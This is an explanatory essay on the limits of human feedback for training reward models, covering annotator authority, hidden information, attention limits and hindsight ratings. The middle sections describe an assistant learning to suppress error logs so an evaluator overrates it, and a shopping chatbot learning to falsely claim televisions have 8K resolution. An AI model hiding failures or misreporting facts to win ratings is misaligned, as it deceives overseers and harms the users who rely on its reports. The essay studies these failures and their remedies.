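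If the annotators have authority, there may be no independent answer that would make their label wrong. One can still ask whether the designers chose the panel fairly and whether the panel kept to its task. Coyne thinks a lone annotator lacks this authority, which requires a random or representative group and probably also the designers' consent. But if such a group votes six to five to print the word, the vote gives the designers a reason to comply, even if they think the decision is a mistake.

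The annotators' role also affects what a reward model's accuracy means. Coyne classes InstructGPT as a case of extension, partly because its developers generally rejected would-be annotators who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. If an annotator agrees with the developers on 75% of pairs, a reward model that predicts her perfectly will match the developers on only 75%. The more relevant test for such a project would compare the model with the developers' own verdicts on new pairs.

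Agreement between annotators is similarly ambiguous. It is a good sign if they are all trying to apply the designers' standards or identify the same fact. But Coyne points out that annotators who represent a divided public should disagree, so a developer who removes outliers removes part of what she set out to measure. InstructGPT's instructions didn't specify whose standard of harm to use. Coyne suggests that annotators given such instructions will answer different questions, which may partly explain why they so often disagree.

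Even if a reward model correctly predicted how a representative panel would vote on a million new responses, it wouldn't acquire the panel's right to decide, just as a pollster who forecasts an election perfectly doesn't acquire the voters' right to choose the winner. The panel could perhaps delegate its right, since Coyne notes that people with authority often do, but it would need to know what it was delegating.

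Coyne recommends different roles for annotators depending on the question. They should supply evidence about whether a medical dose is correct and about what a community finds offensive, extend the designers' judgement on tone, and exercise authority over political controversies. He calls the choice of role "effectively a metaethical question", so people will disagree about some of his answers. For example, he treats offensiveness as a matter of community standards, but a moral realist could object that a majority can be blind to its own prejudices.

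### A failure that looks better when nobody reports it

Judges can also make mistakes because they see too little, like the annotator who labelled "Take the 8.15 train" without knowing the day. The problem is worse when the AI system has information the judge lacks, which is increasingly common as assistants run software and search the web out of the user's sight.

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse an assistant that installs two pieces of software, a driver and then a program that needs it. The evaluator sees only a log. By adding a few characters to its command, the assistant can stop any error message from reaching the log. If the log mentions only the driver, the evaluator can't tell whether the assistant stopped there or tried the second installation, failed and hid the error. Suppose that she thinks the two equally likely and rates the log by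 its expected value:

| What the assistant did | True value | Evaluator's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Installed both | 11 | 11 |
| Installed the driver and stopped | 1 | −2 |
| Failed at the second installation and reported it | −4 | −4 |
| Failed at the second installation and hid it | −5 | −2 |

The hidden failure is worth 1 point less than the reported one because the evaluator would dislike the concealment, but she rates it 2 points higher. This log could have come from either of two outcomes, worth 1 and −5, so she gives it their average, −2.

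If *p* is the probability she gives to a hidden failure and *r* is the penalty for hiding it, her rating of the silent log is 1 − p(5 + r). This exceeds the −4 for an honest report whenever

p < 5 / (5 + r)

With a penalty of 1, she would have to be more than 83% sure that silence meant a hidden failure before honesty paid.

The assistant has to decide whether to suppress errors before it knows whether any will occur. If the second installation works 80% of the time, leaving errors visible has a true expected value of 0.8 × 11 + 0.2 × (−4) = 8.0, and the evaluator's ratings also average 8.0. Suppressing them has a true expected value of 7.8, but the evaluator's ratings average 8.4. Training with a reward model that predicted these ratings perfectly would therefore teach the assistant to hide its failures. More ratings from the same evaluator would only strengthen the model's estimate that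 a silent log is worth −2.

A more suspicious evaluator causes a different problem. If she is 90% sure that silence means a hidden failure, she rates the silent log −4.4, so the assistant no longer gains by hiding errors. But an assistant that sensibly stopped after installing the driver also gets −4.4. Suppose the second installation works only 30% of the time. Attempting it with errors visible is worth 0.5 on average, which is less than the 1 point from stopping, but training will favour the attempt because she rates it much higher than a silent log.

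In the first case, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation, the assistant makes the evaluator overestimate its performance. In the second, which they call overjustification, it gives up real value to avoid being underestimated. They prove that if training selects a strategy that isn't truly best over one that is, the selected strategy must involve at least one of these behaviours, provided that what happens fully determines what the evaluator sees. The proof also assumes unlimited comparisons and an evaluator who follows her beliefs consistently. Real evaluators are less consistent, so the problem is probably worse in practice than the theorem implies.

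### Scoring what the judge thought she saw

If a developer knew what the evaluator believed, she could treat the rating as a judgement of that belief rather than of what happened. She would then read a rating of −2 as an average of two possibilities, not as the value of a hidden failure.

Knowing the evaluator's beliefs exactly isn't always enough to recover their values from the ratings. Lang and colleagues show that in the installation example, several sets of values fit the ratings equally well. The average would still be −2, for instance, if stopping were worth −9 and a hidden failure 5, and a system trained on those values would learn to hide errors. In a similar example about a different program, the ratings and beliefs together do determine every value that matters. Lang and colleagues tested each example with two settings. Ordinary training found the best strategy in none of the four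 cases. Training that took the evaluator's beliefs into account found it in three, though the researchers attribute one of those successes to luck.

Few people assign a probability to every sequence of events that could have produced a log. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) therefore describes beliefs in terms of features, such as whether a program works or has a security hole. In this model, an evaluator's rating is the sum of the values of the features she believes are present.

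Suppose a reviewer gives working code 2 points and a security hole −5. Program A works but has a hole that she overlooks, so she rates it 2. A developer who knows about the hole and assumes she saw it will conclude that security holes do no harm. If the developer knows she overlooked it, he can conclude only that working code is worth 2, because her rating is consistent with any value for the hole, including a positive one.

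The reviewer then notices a hole in program B, which also works, and rates it −3. The developer can work out that a hole lowers a rating by 5 points, so program A deserves −3 rather than the 2 the reviewer gave it. The mistaken rating is now useful because the developer knows what the mistake was.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the developer can recover the evaluator's values if every combination of features that a real output could have is a weighted sum of combinations that the evaluator believed she was rating. Program A alone doesn't meet this condition, because the reviewer never believed she was looking at a hole. Prior knowledge can make up for some missing ratings. In an example about children's stories, three ratings are enough to determine a child's attitude to four features, because the developer already knows that the child's liking for scary stories is the exact opposite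 of her liking for moral lessons.

The developer must also know which features matter to the evaluator, how much of each an output really has, and how much of each the evaluator believed it had. Lang and Forré show that a substitute for the exact description of the evaluator is enough if it can express every pattern of values and ratings that the true description allows, and if its own features meet the condition on combinations. They suggest building a substitute from large pretrained models, whose internal representations may already include the features people care about. This is a preliminary proposal in a theoretical paper, so how well it would work is an open question.

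Even if the method works, it corrects only mistakes about what an output contains and leaves the evaluator's values unchanged. If the reviewer thinks security holes are harmless, the developer will learn that she values them at 0 and won't mark programs down for having them. Someone who holds a dispositional theory might accept this, since on such theories what is good usually depends on what people would favour if they knew the facts. A realist would want to know whether the reviewer was right about security holes.

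### Differences that judges overlook

A judge can have all the evidence in front of her and not take it in. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, models this with one equation for each pair of responses:

log-odds of choosing A = default + attention × (value of A − value of B)

The default covers anything that attracts people to a response regardless of its merits, such as neat formatting or being listed first. The attention term is large when the difference between the responses is easy to see and close to zero when finding it takes careful checking.

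If 60% of people choose A, the log-odds are about 0.4. At least three explanations fit:

| Explanation | Difference in value | Attention | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is slightly better | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
| A is much better, but few people notice why | 4 | 0.1 | 0 |
| A is worse but more attractive | −1 | 1 | 1.4 |

Xing proves that this ambiguity arises for any percentages a developer observes and any values she assigns to the responses, because some set of defaults always makes the two consistent. A larger network or more comparisons of the same kind can't help, since every explanation predicts the same choices. She can make progress only by adding assumptions about attention and defaults, or by measuring something other than choices.

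Under the Bradley–Terry model, a nearly even split means that two responses are nearly equal, which is the explanation in the table's first row. Xing separates comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". The hidden ones are more dangerous because people overlook differences such as a subtle error in a fluent answer.

Uneven attention can also reverse a ranking even when a majority judges every pair correctly. In one of Xing's examples, A is worth 2, B is worth 1 and C is worth 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, so 88% choose B. A's merits are subtle, so only 60% choose A over B and 60% choose A over C. The best Bradley–Terry fit puts B first. The Borda count can produce the same reversal when people want different things, but here everybody would agree on the ranking if they looked closely enough.

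There is suggestive evidence that this happens with AI outputs. Xing analysed 15,001 votes from Chatbot Arena on 74 pairs of language models. Circular preferences accounted for 4.2% of the variation in log-odds, compared with an average of 2.5% in simulations where a single score explained every vote. A difference this large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. Uneven attention could cause it, but Xing says that pooling votes from different people about different prompts could too.

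Response times may help to separate the explanations. In an existing dataset, 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. They took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. Response times therefore gave some information about the size of the difference, which a single choice barely did. Annotation platforms usually record these times. But people in this task could see everything they needed to judge, while an annotator who overlooks a false claim in an answer may choose quickly and confidently. A developer who treated every fast choice as a sign of a large difference in value could therefore put too much trust in mistaken labels.

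### Asking again after the consequences

Many of the facts that a judge lacks come out later. A shopper who has just talked to a helpful chatbot doesn't know whether the television it recommended will suit her, but she will know in a week. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *RLHS* that collecting ratings straight after a conversation encourages a chatbot to raise people's expectations, because the ratings depend on people's predictions, which the chatbot can influence.

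The test used simulated shoppers. A chatbot could see the features of three products, and the shopper had to ask it about them before buying one or none. Buying nothing was worth 0, and buying a product without the required feature was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price among the suitable products divided by the price paid, so a shopper who paid $800 when the cheapest suitable product was $600 got 0.75. A large language model played the shopper, simulated the outcome and supplied the ratings.

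When the chatbot trained on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose steadily while the true value of the purchases fell below zero. In one conversation, it told a shopper who wanted 8K resolution that two of the televisions had it, although none did. When the simulated shopper gave ratings only after learning how the purchase had turned out, satisfaction and true value both rose, and the chatbot truthfully said that no television had 8K resolution. The chatbot trained with hindsight also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, although it had trained only on shopping conversations.

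Even an inaccurate simulation removes the incentive to mislead if it never receives the chatbot's claims, because exaggerating the resolution then can't improve the simulated result. An inaccurate simulation can still produce bad ratings. Most of the results come from a language model standing in for people, but Liang and colleagues report that real participants in an online study were better off and more satisfied with the chatbot trained on hindsight, which makes it more likely that the finding carries over to people.

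Ratings given in hindsight can also be misleading, because good advice sometimes turns out badly. A shopper may blame the chatbot that recommended a reliable television if hers breaks. Averaging over many outcomes would reduce this problem, and is easy to do in simulation. Some consequences also never become apparent to the person giving the rating. A student whose assistant writes all her essays may be delighted with her marks for years without finding out how well she would have learned to write if she had written them herself.

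### Considered judgement as the only standard

A defender of reward models could reply that nobody can compare a score directly with how good an output is. When a developer decides that a label was wrong, she relies on another judgement, such as her own, an expert's or the same annotator's a week later. So perhaps tracking what is good can only mean predicting people's considered judgements.

We find out about value by judging, but this doesn't settle what value is. Similarly, people can check a thermometer only against other measurements, but that doesn't make temperature whatever thermometers read. A realist can accept that considered judgement is our best evidence about value but hold that it might be wrong. A dispositional theorist can accept that matching considered judgements amounts to tracking what is good, provided that "considered" covers the conditions in her theory. An expressivist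 will rely on the judgements she endorses but deny that "good" means "endorsed after reflection".

All of them would prefer the verdict of a reviewer who noticed the security hole to that of one who missed it, so the reply gives little support to ordinary labels. A developer could measure how far her labels fall short by asking people to rejudge 500 comparisons from her training data with plenty of time, access to sources and, where possible, knowledge of what happened next. If 15% of the verdicts changed, a reward model that predicted the original labels perfectly would match the new verdicts only 85% of the time.

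The reply is weaker where careful people continue to disagree. Two thoughtful annotators may read everything relevant about assisted dying and still differ over how frankly an assistant should discuss it. Appealing to "considered judgement" then doesn't yield a single answer, so a developer would need either a reason to trust one side more or a fair procedure for deciding. Coyne thinks authority may be appropriate in cases of this kind.

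Considered judgements also change, and Sparks worries that training machines to predict moral judgements risks "calcifying" moral thought. He also objects that such machines wouldn't really be making moral judgements, because they couldn't question whether their own goals were good. This second objection matters less for a reward model, which can score answers well without reflecting on anything.

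The worry that reward models will keep people's judgements from changing is harder to dismiss. A reward model that perfectly predicted what thoughtful people believed in 1800 would have given low scores to some of the arguments that later changed their minds, and a language model trained on those scores would have learned not to make them. To avoid the same mistake now, a developer would have to keep collecting new judgements, including on answers that the current reward model scores badly and the language model now rarely writes.
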